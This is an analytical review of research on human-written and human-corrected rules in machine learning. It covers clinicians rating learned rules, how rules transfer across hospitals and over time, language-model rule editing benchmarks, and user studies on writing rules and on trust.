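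*More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), a reflection by developers of HACHI, says that clinicians' feedback went well beyond what the developers had expected. The brain-injury task supports this, since the team found leaked diagnoses that a search for higher scores would have exploited. It is less clear that only clinicians could have found them, because the published study now includes a checklist of common faults, and a language model could work through much of it.

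The other studies each isolate a different factor. In the IBM experiment, people and a program chose from the same 188 rules, and the people did worse on average, but nobody varied the number of rounds. Roy Choudhury and colleagues compared the same system before and after corrections, so the gain came from the corrections and not from extra searching, but the corrections contained no errors. Xu and colleagues had no person in the process. Their ablation compared sources of starting evidence but used the same revision procedure each time, so it can't show how much the revising contributed.

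A direct test would start three groups from the same rules and give each the same number of rounds. Experts would revise the rules in one group and a language model would revise them in another, both seeing the same errors. In the third, a program would search for the same computing time without feedback. The test would need several experts, because the four IBM participants' results ranged from 0.11 to 0.55 with the same tool, and a study with a single expert could have produced a result anywhere in that range.

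## Whether rules carry over to new places, data and models

When a bank opens a branch in another country, its written lending rules may work better there than its trained model, because the person who writes a rule can leave out patterns that hold only locally, while training picks up any pattern that reduces errors on the data. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, recall a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them faster and more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would put those patients in danger. A doctor would be unlikely to write such a rule, knowing that the treatment explains the pattern.

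Local habits also change over time. *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments* (Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta, 2026) describes a model trained to detect coronary artery disease from exercise ECGs recorded in 2010. The correct answers came from angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Until 2012, clinicians referred patients for angiography only if the ECG showed one particular sign, so the model learned only from patients with that sign. Among other patients from 2010, 79% of those it flagged had the disease. Among 92 patients from 2025, 46% of those it flagged and 51% of those it cleared had the disease, so its answers no longer helped identify who was ill.

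Rules can also depend on local conditions, like the bank's income threshold or the hospital code in one of the Leiden rules. Even a rule that names a true cause can fail if the new hospital records the variable differently. Building the rule into the model, as the cooling system's output layer did, doesn't solve this problem, because the model's outputs would satisfy the rule even where it is wrong.

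### Asking clinicians which rules to trust

Gennatas and colleagues let a program find the rules and then asked clinicians to assess them. The data covered 24,508 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. The task was to predict death in hospital from 17 variables, such as age and heart rate. The method, expert-augmented machine learning, works as follows:

1. Train many small decision trees and turn each path through a tree into a rule.
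2. Give each rule a weight in a linear model, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. In this case, 126 rules remained.
3. Show clinicians the group of patients that each rule covers. Ask them to rate the group's risk of death on a five-point scale, compared with all patients.
4. Rank the rules by the clinicians' average rating, and again by the actual death rate in each group.
5. Retrain the linear model, relying less on rules whose two ranks are far apart.

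Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco rated the rules without seeing the death rates. They took 41 minutes each on average, or about ten hours in total. The groups they rated as riskier usually had higher death rates.

There are two versions of step 5. The hard version discards every rule whose ranks differ by more than a chosen amount. The soft version keeps all the rules but adds this penalty for each rule's weight c:

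λ · (1 + γ · |rank difference| / (s + 4·s_max)) · c²

Here s measures how much the clinicians' ratings of the rule varied, and s_max is the largest value of s for any rule. The user chooses λ and γ. With γ = 1, s = 0.5 and s_max = 1, a rank difference of 45 multiplies the basic penalty by 11, and a difference of 9 multiplies it by 3. Disagreement among clinicians reduces the extra penalty by at most 20%. This penalty applies when a model uses a rule, unlike the soft constraints described earlier, which penalise a model for breaking one.

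### The confounder behind the disagreements

Gennatas and colleagues found two faults in the data by examining the rules with the largest rank differences. In the first, clinicians expected a group of patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale to be at much higher risk than they were. Staff can't assess the responsiveness of patients with a breathing tube, and the database gave these patients the lowest possible score. Of the 1,236 patients without a tube who scored below 8, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 patients with a tube.

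The second fault concerned the oxygen ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Clinicians expected patients with a high ratio to do well, but in the data these patients had a higher risk. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, about 333. Most patients without a measurement had no breathing tube, so a rule with a threshold just above 333 excluded them and mainly covered patients with a tube. Above a ratio of 337, 13% of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one.

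The breathing tube was therefore a hidden confounder, a variable missing from the data that affected both the recorded values and the risk of death. The model had learned to use the oxygen ratio as a sign of the tube. A rule based on this link could fail in a hospital that measures the ratio in every patient. Ranking the variables by importance would not have exposed the problem, because the ratio ranked first both for a model trained on the deaths and for one trained to predict the clinicians' ratings.

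The clinicians also made mistakes. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 whose other measurements were good, and underestimated the risk from high levels of urea and bilirubin, which doctors already know are linked to death. The method penalises a rule in the same way whether the data or the clinicians are wrong, so some correct rules lose influence too. Someone should therefore investigate the largest disagreements before retraining.

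### Later patients and smaller training sets

A newer release of the Boston database provided two new test sets, one with the same patients after the database's maintainers had recoded some variables, and one with new patients from 2008 to 2012. Discarding disputed rules made predictions worse on held-out patients from the original release but better on both new sets, though performance fell again when only the 53 least disputed rules were left.

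A model restricted to the less disputed rules also needed less training data. Tested on the new release, it stopped improving at about 400 training patients, while a model with all 126 rules needed about 800. The restricted model was still significantly better with 6,400 training patients, but this advantage disappeared when the training patients also came from the new release.

A smaller rule set might generalise better no matter who chose the rules, and Gennatas and colleagues did not test this by discarding the same number at random. The soft version partly tests it. With γ = 0, the penalty ignores the clinicians' ratings and treats every rule alike, and higher values of γ gave better results on both new sets. The ratings therefore seem to have helped in some way beyond simplifying the rule set.

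All the patients came from one hospital, so these tests covered changes in coding and time but not in place. If a user chooses λ by testing on patients like those in the training data, the best value will be zero, which ignores the clinicians, so finding a useful value requires data from a different setting. Similarly, a bank would need some results from its new branch before it could tell how much to trust its loan officers' ratings.

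### Extubation and liver transplants

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, tested the method at a second site. They trained a model in one children's intensive care unit to predict whether a child would be successfully off the breathing tube 12 hours later. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated the model's 46 rules. The table shows ROC-AUC values after removing the most disputed rules.

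| Rules removed | Later patients in the same unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 11 | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The best gain in the second unit, 0.007 before rounding, was statistically significant, but Digitale and colleagues consider it unlikely to matter clinically. They had no separate data for choosing how many rules to remove, so they reported every version. All seven did better than the original model in the second unit, which suggests that the small gain did not depend on a lucky choice of how many rules to remove.

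Most of the gain came from removing a single rule, which covered children who had been on the tube for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. In the training data, none of them came off the tube successfully 12 hours later, but the clinicians rated their chances as better than average. In the second unit, 40% did. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the short time on the tube misled the clinicians, who may therefore have been right for the wrong reason.

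The units were probably too similar for a large gain. They belong to the same medical centre and use the same records software, and the clinicians who rated the rules worked in one or both. The model also mainly predicted when staff would choose to remove the tube, which isn't always the earliest time a child could manage without it. Clinicians who share the local habits are less likely to notice when a rule reflects those habits.

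The gain from removing disputed rules did not carry over to liver transplants. Fifteen liver specialists rated rules for predicting death in patients whose chronic liver disease had suddenly worsened before the transplant. Removing the most disputed quarter of the rules lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.719 to 0.707 for death within a year, and from 0.707 to 0.678 for death within 90 days. Neither drop was statistically significant. The 1,384 patients came from three Californian centres but were split randomly between the training and test sets, so the model was not tested on a new hospital.

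### From one hospital to another

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test, with rules from Guangzhou in China and test patients from Boston. They used data from bedside monitors to predict dangerous falls in blood pressure or oxygen. They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest, and a program reduced them to 389. Three clinicians rated these for plausibility, and removing those that were both implausible and relatively inaccurate left 180. A panel of 15 clinicians then revised the rules' conditions, and a program reset the thresholds.

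On 4,177 Boston patients, the final rules had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the best-tuned version of the original forest. The rules detected slightly fewer of the 2,529 events (1,045 compared with 1,109), so the higher score came from fewer false alarms. Their median warning time was also shorter, at 20 minutes compared with 40.

It is unclear how much the clinicians contributed to this gain, because Wang and colleagues did not report how the 389 rules performed in Boston without the clinicians' changes. In Guangzhou, the program's selection raised the F1 score from 0.48 to 0.52, and the clinicians' changes and the new thresholds together raised it to 0.56. Many of the rules' conditions describe trends in a patient's own pulse and blood pressure, which may have made the rules easier to transfer than rules based on local codes.

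Expert knowledge can also transfer well from one hospital to another but badly in the opposite direction. Banerjee and colleagues used brain scans from two hospitals to find where patients' seizures start. One system combined experts' descriptions of the typical signals, using weights learned from one hospital's patients. The table shows the F1 scores at the other hospital for this system, a neural network, and a combination of the two.

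| System | Trained in Phoenix, tested in North Carolina | Trained in North Carolina, tested in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| Expert knowledge | 91.2% | 66.6% |
| Both | 94.9% | 85.6% |

The experts' descriptions were the same in both directions, so the difference must come from the patients and the learned weights. Phoenix had 52 patients, all children, and North Carolina had 31, aged up to 62. The weights may have been less reliable when learned from this smaller, more varied group. The combined system did best in both directions, which suggests that the network and the experts tended to make different mistakes.

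### Rules from people who have seen the new data

Another approach is to ask people for rules after the model has started making mistakes in the new setting. In Nikitin and Kaski (2021), *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation*, people look at cases that the model got wrong and write a rule that would classify them correctly. Training gives each rule a weight, and the system then combines the rules with the old model:

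prediction = α · (old model) + (1 − α) · (weighted rules)

Suppose a model trained on film reviews gives a review of a kitchen knife a 40% chance of being positive, while the rules give it 90%. Combining the two with α = 0.85 gives 47.5%, so the system still calls the review negative, but lowering α to 0.7 gives 55%, and the system calls it positive.

The first user study used artificial points with two features. In the training data, points on the left belonged to class 1 and points on the right to class 0. In the new data, which lay higher up, the classes were reversed. A logistic regression trained on the old points therefore classified all of them correctly and none of the new ones. Adding rules from ten people raised its accuracy on the new points to 99.8% and lowered it to 99.5% on the old ones. Giving the model labels for new points instead of rules resulted in 99.5% accuracy on the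 new points but 0.5% on the old ones.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of rules over labels. Logistic regression draws a single straight boundary, which cannot separate the classes in both the old and the new points. A decision tree trained on labels from both sets could separate them easily. The rules helped partly because they let the system combine the two features.

Accuracy on the new points also depended on whose rules were used. With only one person's rules, it was at least 98.5% for seven of the ten participants, but 1.5%, 47% and 50% for the other three. All three people who had seen a tenth of the data wrote successful rules, compared with one of the three who had seen only a hundredth. The rules worked on the new points largely because the people who wrote them had already seen enough of those points.

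The second study was closer to a real application. A model trained on film reviews was applied to reviews on 25 other topics, such as electronics and jewellery. Ten people wrote 281 rules, ranging from the presence of a word like "funny" to patterns that match "it's the best" followed by anything. For most topics, the system was more accurate with these rules than without feedback or with labels as feedback. It beat all the alternatives on only four topics, though these alternatives included a model trained on reviews of the topic itself. The results depended heavily on α. The best values were similar across topics, but someone adapting a model would still need some labelled reviews to find a good value.

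### Correcting a rule in a text game

A rule can also carry over because it leaves the local details to a separate source. Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to tidy rooms in a game played through written commands. The program learned a separate rule for each type of action, and a person corrected the one for taking things out of containers:

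- before: if a container is in the room, then take objects out of it
- after: if an object is not in a place where it belongs, then take it

On hard games with objects new to the program, this correction raised the score from 0.85 to the maximum of 1.0. The average number of steps fell from 37.4 to 19.8, close to the 17.7 that people needed. With familiar objects in new arrangements, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

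These figures come from a single, unusually poor training run. Over five runs, the uncorrected program averaged 0.94 on hard games with new objects, so there is less room to improve a typical run. But the example shows how a small edit can help in many new situations. Similarly, the programs learned from experts' corrections also worked on cancer trials where experts had made no corrections.

The corrected rule works for new objects because the game provides facts about where household objects belong, taken from ConceptNet, a public database. If the facts about a new object were missing or wrong, the rule would fail. A bank could similarly replace "income > 50,000" with "income above the local median" and keep that wording in every country, provided it has reliable local figures.

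### "Portability" in language-model editing

Researchers who edit language models, changing particular knowledge in a trained model without retraining it from scratch, use "portability" in a narrower sense. In *RuleEdit*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) define it as the success rate on specific cases that follow from an edited rule. In one of their examples, the rule is that drivers with a breath alcohol level between 0.20% and 0.80% lose their licence for six months and pay a $1,000 fine. To test portability, they ask the model for the penalty at 0.56%. They measure separately whether the model can repeat the rule and whether it recognises a reworded version.

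The editing method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. One network compresses each new rule into a set of numbers and stores it. When a question arrives, another network combines the relevant rules and feeds the result into every layer of the model. The table shows portability scores for LLaMA-2-7B on a mixture of legal, medical and historical rules.

| Rules edited | Best earlier method | New method |
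|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3 | 68.7 |
| 10 | 45.4 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 44.3 |
| All test rules | 11.2 | 39.3 |

The reported improvement of 28.1% is the difference in the last row, so it means 28.1 points on a 100-point scale. The new method was worse after three edits and only later scored higher, because the earlier methods got worse much faster. Its final score of 39.3 is still low. The score is an F1 measure of the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so an answer that gave the right suspension but wrongly gave a $500 fine would still score about 86, counting whole words.

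Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, took up the problem with a different benchmark, also called RuleEdit. They expanded it from 80 to 200 mathematics and physics rules, each given as a formula, a description and a numerical example. To find where a model stores each form, they disrupted its processing of the rule's name, restored one layer at a time and measured how far the correct answer recovered. Formulas and descriptions depended most on earlier layers, and numerical examples on middle ones.

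Their method therefore edits the two groups of layers separately. Averaged over four models, it raised portability by 13.91 percentage points over the strongest earlier method, and consistency across the three forms by 50.19 points. Part of the gain in consistency may come from a difference in procedure, because the new method edits all three forms of a rule, while the earlier methods edited each form on its own.

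The rules in this benchmark are deliberately false. For example, the geometric mean of two numbers, √(a × b), becomes √(a + b). For 16 and 9, the edited model should answer 5, although the true geometric mean is 12. A perfect portability score would mean the model applies the false rule every time.

This is why the 28.1 points can't be compared with a gain across hospitals. In the editing test, the answers follow from the rule by construction, so the test measures only whether the model applies it. In the second children's unit, patients' outcomes could contradict a rule, and the test measured whether the model's predictions were right. The two figures also have different units and baselines. Zhou and colleagues measured word overlap against other editing methods, while the children's unit compared ROC-AUC for the same model with and without clinicians' ratings. The gain of 0.007 in the children's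 unit is tiny, but unlike the 28.1 points, it is evidence about a new place.

The editing results also don't show that an edit can move to a new model. Wang and colleagues located formulas in layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J-6B but in layers 7 to 9 of LLaMA-3-8B, so a developer who replaces one with the other has to redo every edit. A rule written in words can be given to the new model unchanged, though the model may apply it differently.

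## How well people write and correct rules

Methods that take rules from users assume that those users can write precise ones. A credit officer, for example, has to know the bank's policy, express it in variables that the bank records, choose the right thresholds and foresee whom the rule will cover. Everyday explanations are less precise. *Talking Back*, by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, describes someone who justifies one hiring decision by the candidate's PhD and publications, and another by industrial experience and grant income. Each explanation applies only to similar candidates. A program that took the first as a general rule would hire everyone with a PhD and many publications, including people the recruiter would turn down for other reasons. Users also differ in expertise, so a program should treat some explanations as fact and others only as advice.

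### Five nephrologists and one drug

Experts may also disagree with one another. Kang, Chiu and colleagues checked for this in *Towards Model-informed Precision Dosing with Expert-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (2021) before using experts' advice to retrain a model. They studied doses of erythropoietin (EPO), a drug that treats anaemia in patients with kidney failure. Doctors try to keep these patients' haemoglobin between 10.5 and 11.5 grams per decilitre. A program learned rules from the records of 283 patients at a hospital in Taiwan. Each rule defines a group of patients and predicts how their haemoglobin will change at a given dose.

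Five nephrologists then recommended doses for a set of 280 patients. Kang and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The doctors' agreement was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.83, so they disagreed about a fifth as much as they would by chance. This is good agreement on doses, but it doesn't measure agreement on rules. Two doctors may recommend the same dose, one because the patient's haemoglobin has fallen and the other because the patient has had no iron. They would then disagree about a patient to whom only one of these reasons applies. The nephrologists considered a few of the learned rules questionable, but Kang and colleagues give no figure for agreement on the rules.

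After retraining the model with the doctors' recommendations, Kang and colleagues compared an old rule with a similar new one. Two of the conditions stayed the same and are left out here:

- before: if the weekly EPO dose three visits ago was above 0.125 and the haemoglobin change two visits ago was above −0.1, then predicted change = −0.46 + 0.25 × dose
- after: if the weekly EPO dose three visits ago was above 0.2 and the patient received no Sucrofer at the previous visit, then predicted change = −0.61 + 0.25 × dose

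The dose at which the rule predicts stable haemoglobin rises from about 1.8 to 2.4 units. That makes medical sense, because Sucrofer is an iron supplement and patients without it may need more EPO. But the algorithm, not a doctor, chose the new condition after retraining, and a tree learned from slightly different data can change for many reasons. Kang and colleagues report no test error for the new model, so we don't know whether its predictions improved. They also don't explain what haemoglobin change the new records contained for doses that doctors recommended but patients had never received.

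### Plausible rules, uncertain thresholds

In their work on editable decision trees, Chen and colleagues first watched 14 students write rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each student received a guideline rule that a program had learned from data. Most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning, even though the guideline was more accurate. One said focusing on accuracy might lead her to "illogical choices".

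The students often knew which variables mattered but not where to set the thresholds, and asked for facts such as the normal range for resting blood pressure. Many revised their rules several times without reaching satisfactory accuracy, and one abandoned hers after four rounds.

The main experiment, with 43 people, measured how much a program could help. Participants who edited alone made 14 changes per task on average and took 7.2 minutes. Those who could ask the program to adjust thresholds or reorganise the tree made nine changes and took 3.4 minutes. They accepted about 90% of its suggestions, which may mean that the suggestions were good or that people deferred to them. One participant decided to "just follow the AI and see" after the program repeatedly dropped the age variable. The help improved accuracy in this experiment, but a program trained on the bank's old decisions could lead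 a credit officer to restore the old age limit.

Editing rules also seemed to help people understand the model. Without looking at the rules, participants who had edited them alone correctly predicted the house-price model's answer 83% of the time, compared with 62% for those who could only read them. However, the readers' model conflicted with the guideline they had just studied, while the editors could bring theirs into line with it. Part of the difference may be because the editors' model was more predictable.

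### Noticing that a rule is too broad

A slightly wrong threshold affects only cases near it, but a missing condition can affect hundreds. In *Let's Keep It Safe*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019) designed an interface that lets people without programming skills see such effects. They tested it on Riddle Books, a children's mathematics game with around 540 situations. Education experts had written about 100 hints, each for one situation in which a student was stuck, but a hint that helps in one situation may mislead in another. For example, a hint to add a block for six cats is wrong if the student has already added it.

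Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote rules for where each hint was safe:

1. The interface shows a hint and a situation in which it is known to be safe.
2. The worker builds a rule from drop-down menus.
3. The worker presses a button to see examples of situations that the rule includes and excludes.
4. The worker changes the rule or moves on to the next hint.

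The menus also let users place brackets, which matter when a rule contains both "and" and "or". For example, the rule "the road is wet and the tyres resist hydroplaning, or the road is snowy and the tyres are studded" would require studded tyres on a wet road if it were read from left to right. Users choose whether the next condition belongs inside or outside the last bracket, and Mandel and colleagues prove that this choice is enough to express any logical combination of the available conditions.

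The examples in step 3 could expose a rule that is too broad. For instance, a worker who forgot to require that the block is missing might see an included situation whose diagram already contains it. During the tutorial, a help button also checked whether the rule included roughly the right number of situations. Mandel and colleagues did not test the interface without these aids, so it is unclear how much the aids helped. Their quality filter discarded rules that excluded the known safe situation, so it caught only rules that were too narrow and would have passed one that allowed the hint everywhere.

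One study compared rule writing with a simpler task, in which workers judged one hint in one situation at a time. Each method cost about $109.

| | One case at a time | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with approved cases after filtering | 26 | 7 |
| Hint–situation pairs approved as safe | 269 | 1,246 |
| Share of a sample that was really safe | 24% | 41% |

The difference in the last row was statistically significant, but the rules came from only seven people, and a single bad rule can produce many errors. If the samples are representative, the rules approved about 510 safe pairs and 735 unsafe ones, compared with 65 safe and 204 unsafe for the simpler task. Rule writing was therefore more precise but would have let through over three times as many bad hints. Mandel and colleagues recommend that experts confirm the results before anyone uses them.

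Asking people for reasons may help more than training them. In an earlier test of the simpler task, requiring a written explanation for every "yes" raised the share of approvals that were correct from 30% to 87%, though the second figure is based on only 15 approvals. Extra practice questions made no difference. A rule editor could ask for a reason whenever a change widens a rule, but Mandel and colleagues did not try this.

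Retraining on an edited rule can also change decisions in cases the rule doesn't cover, which users won't see if they check only the cases it covers. *AIMEE* shows how the model's decision boundary moves after a user edits a rule, and compares the old and new models. The bank could use this comparison to discover that lowering the age limit had also changed decisions for applicants without a degree. In two user studies of *AIMEE*, with 23 participants in total, people interpreted the rules correctly, which is necessary but not sufficient for editing them well.

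### Edits that help one case and harm others

Even a detailed preview can encourage edits that make a model worse overall. *RuleEdit* (Lee and Teo, 2026), unrelated to the language-model benchmarks of the same name, studied nine therapists experienced in stroke rehabilitation and 12 other health workers and students. A neural network used videos to assess how well stroke patients moved a hand to the mouth. Participants could correct the network's labels or change the thresholds of simple rules about movement, and the system then combined these rules with the network's predictions.

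Before committing an edit, everyone saw a forecast of its effect on performance. In one condition, they also saw a map of how cases would move relative to similar ones. The table shows the change in performance compared with the original model.

| Use of the feedback | Forecast only | Forecast and map |
|---|---|---|
| For the patient concerned | +11.5% | +36.4% |
| Pooled across patients | +2.4% | −5.1% |

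The map made feedback about three times as useful for the individual patient, but the pooled feedback left the model worse than if nobody had given any. Experience reduced the damage. With the map, the pooled result was 3.0% below the original model for the therapists and 6.5% below it for the others. At best, retraining one model on everyone's feedback improved the assessment of range of motion by 2.0% but worsened the assessment of compensating movements, such as leaning forward, by 14.9%.

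One likely reason is that participants worked on cases where they disagreed with the network or where it was wrong, so they fitted their edits to exceptions. Similarly, a credit officer who sees one reliable applicant with an income of 48,000 might lower the income threshold for everybody. Participants also previewed their own edits, so they couldn't see the effect of combining everyone's feedback.

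Rules were more clearly helpful as warnings. In another part of the study, the system alerted participants when three simple rules contradicted the network. Participants accepted 38% of the network's wrong answers with the alerts, compared with 58% without them. Each participant saw only four wrong answers per condition, but overall accuracy also rose, from 70% to 82%.

### What giving feedback does to trust

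Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people trusted a system less when they could correct it. They analysed responses from 153 people, who each reviewed 90 images in which a system had supposedly marked human faces. Everyone judged whether the system was right. About half also corrected its mistakes by adding and deleting boxes, and believed that it would learn from their corrections between rounds.

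The researchers had faked the system. They prepared all its answers in advance, including 18 wrong ones, and varied only whether errors became less common, became more common or stayed equally frequent over the three rounds. People who corrected the boxes estimated the system's accuracy to be lower and reported less trust in it, whether or not it appeared to improve. The effects were small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in the accuracy estimates and 5% in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting errors makes them easier to remember.

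The two groups differed in both what they did and what they believed about the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) varied actions and beliefs separately, then tried a different task.

| Experiment | People | Task | Effect of giving more detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Mark faces | Lower trust and perceived accuracy |
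| 2026, first | 107 | Mark faces | No significant effect on either, but a more negative view of how the system changed |
| 2026, second | 144 | Choose words that reveal a text's subject | No significant effect |
| 2026, third | 94 | Same as the second | No significant effect |

Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference in the first of the new experiments. According to the abstract, feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when answers were objective, but that conclusion depends on the 2020 result. The new experiment reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication.

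In the text experiments, a system decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could replace those words with their own. Honeycutt and colleagues argue that this felt less like correcting mistakes because no list of five words is uniquely right, whereas a face is either there or not. That is plausible, but they did not compare objective and subjective feedback within one task, and the text system, unlike the face detector, gave reasons for its answers.

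All three new experiments kept accuracy at 80%, but participants thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better. A bank should therefore not rely on its staff's impressions to judge whether revised rules have improved a model.

### What simulated users can show

Many tests of the methods described earlier used simulated users instead of people. When a simulated user has the correct rules or labels, like the one used to judge INTERVAL's proposals, the result is an upper bound on what the method can achieve with that kind of answer. Real users fall short of this bound even under favourable conditions. Chen and colleagues showed all their participants the guideline rule, which a simulated user could have copied exactly. After people had edited alone, the tree describing the finished model still differed from the guideline by about three changes on average,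 though converting the model back into a tree may have caused some of that difference.

Perfect simulated users can also make a comparison more convincing if they do worse than real users. For the heart disease task, Chen and colleagues calculated that a program that applied the guideline without error would have to supply 148 labels to match the average participant who edited with help. At 6.6 seconds per label, that is about 16 minutes of work, compared with 3.4 minutes of editing. Real people would make some labelling mistakes and probably need even longer. The result assumes that editors start with a good rule, as these participants did.

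The upper bound doesn't apply when people can contribute something the simulation leaves out. The students who described sudoku errors gave more general answers than the simulated user, and the clinical team working on HACHI found leaked diagnoses that no one had asked them to look for.

Testing a method on randomly altered rules, as was done for FROTE, shows whether it can carry out an arbitrary edit, but not whether a person would make that edit or whether the edit would be right. People's mistakes also follow patterns, such as forgetting a condition or fitting a threshold to one memorable case. Pooling many users' rules can cancel out random errors, but not errors that most of the users share.

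Researchers could collect rules from real people once and run the same rules through several methods. This would separate the quality of the rules from the quality of the method, with little extra work. It would not show how people respond to a preview or a warning, so researchers would still need people to test an interface.
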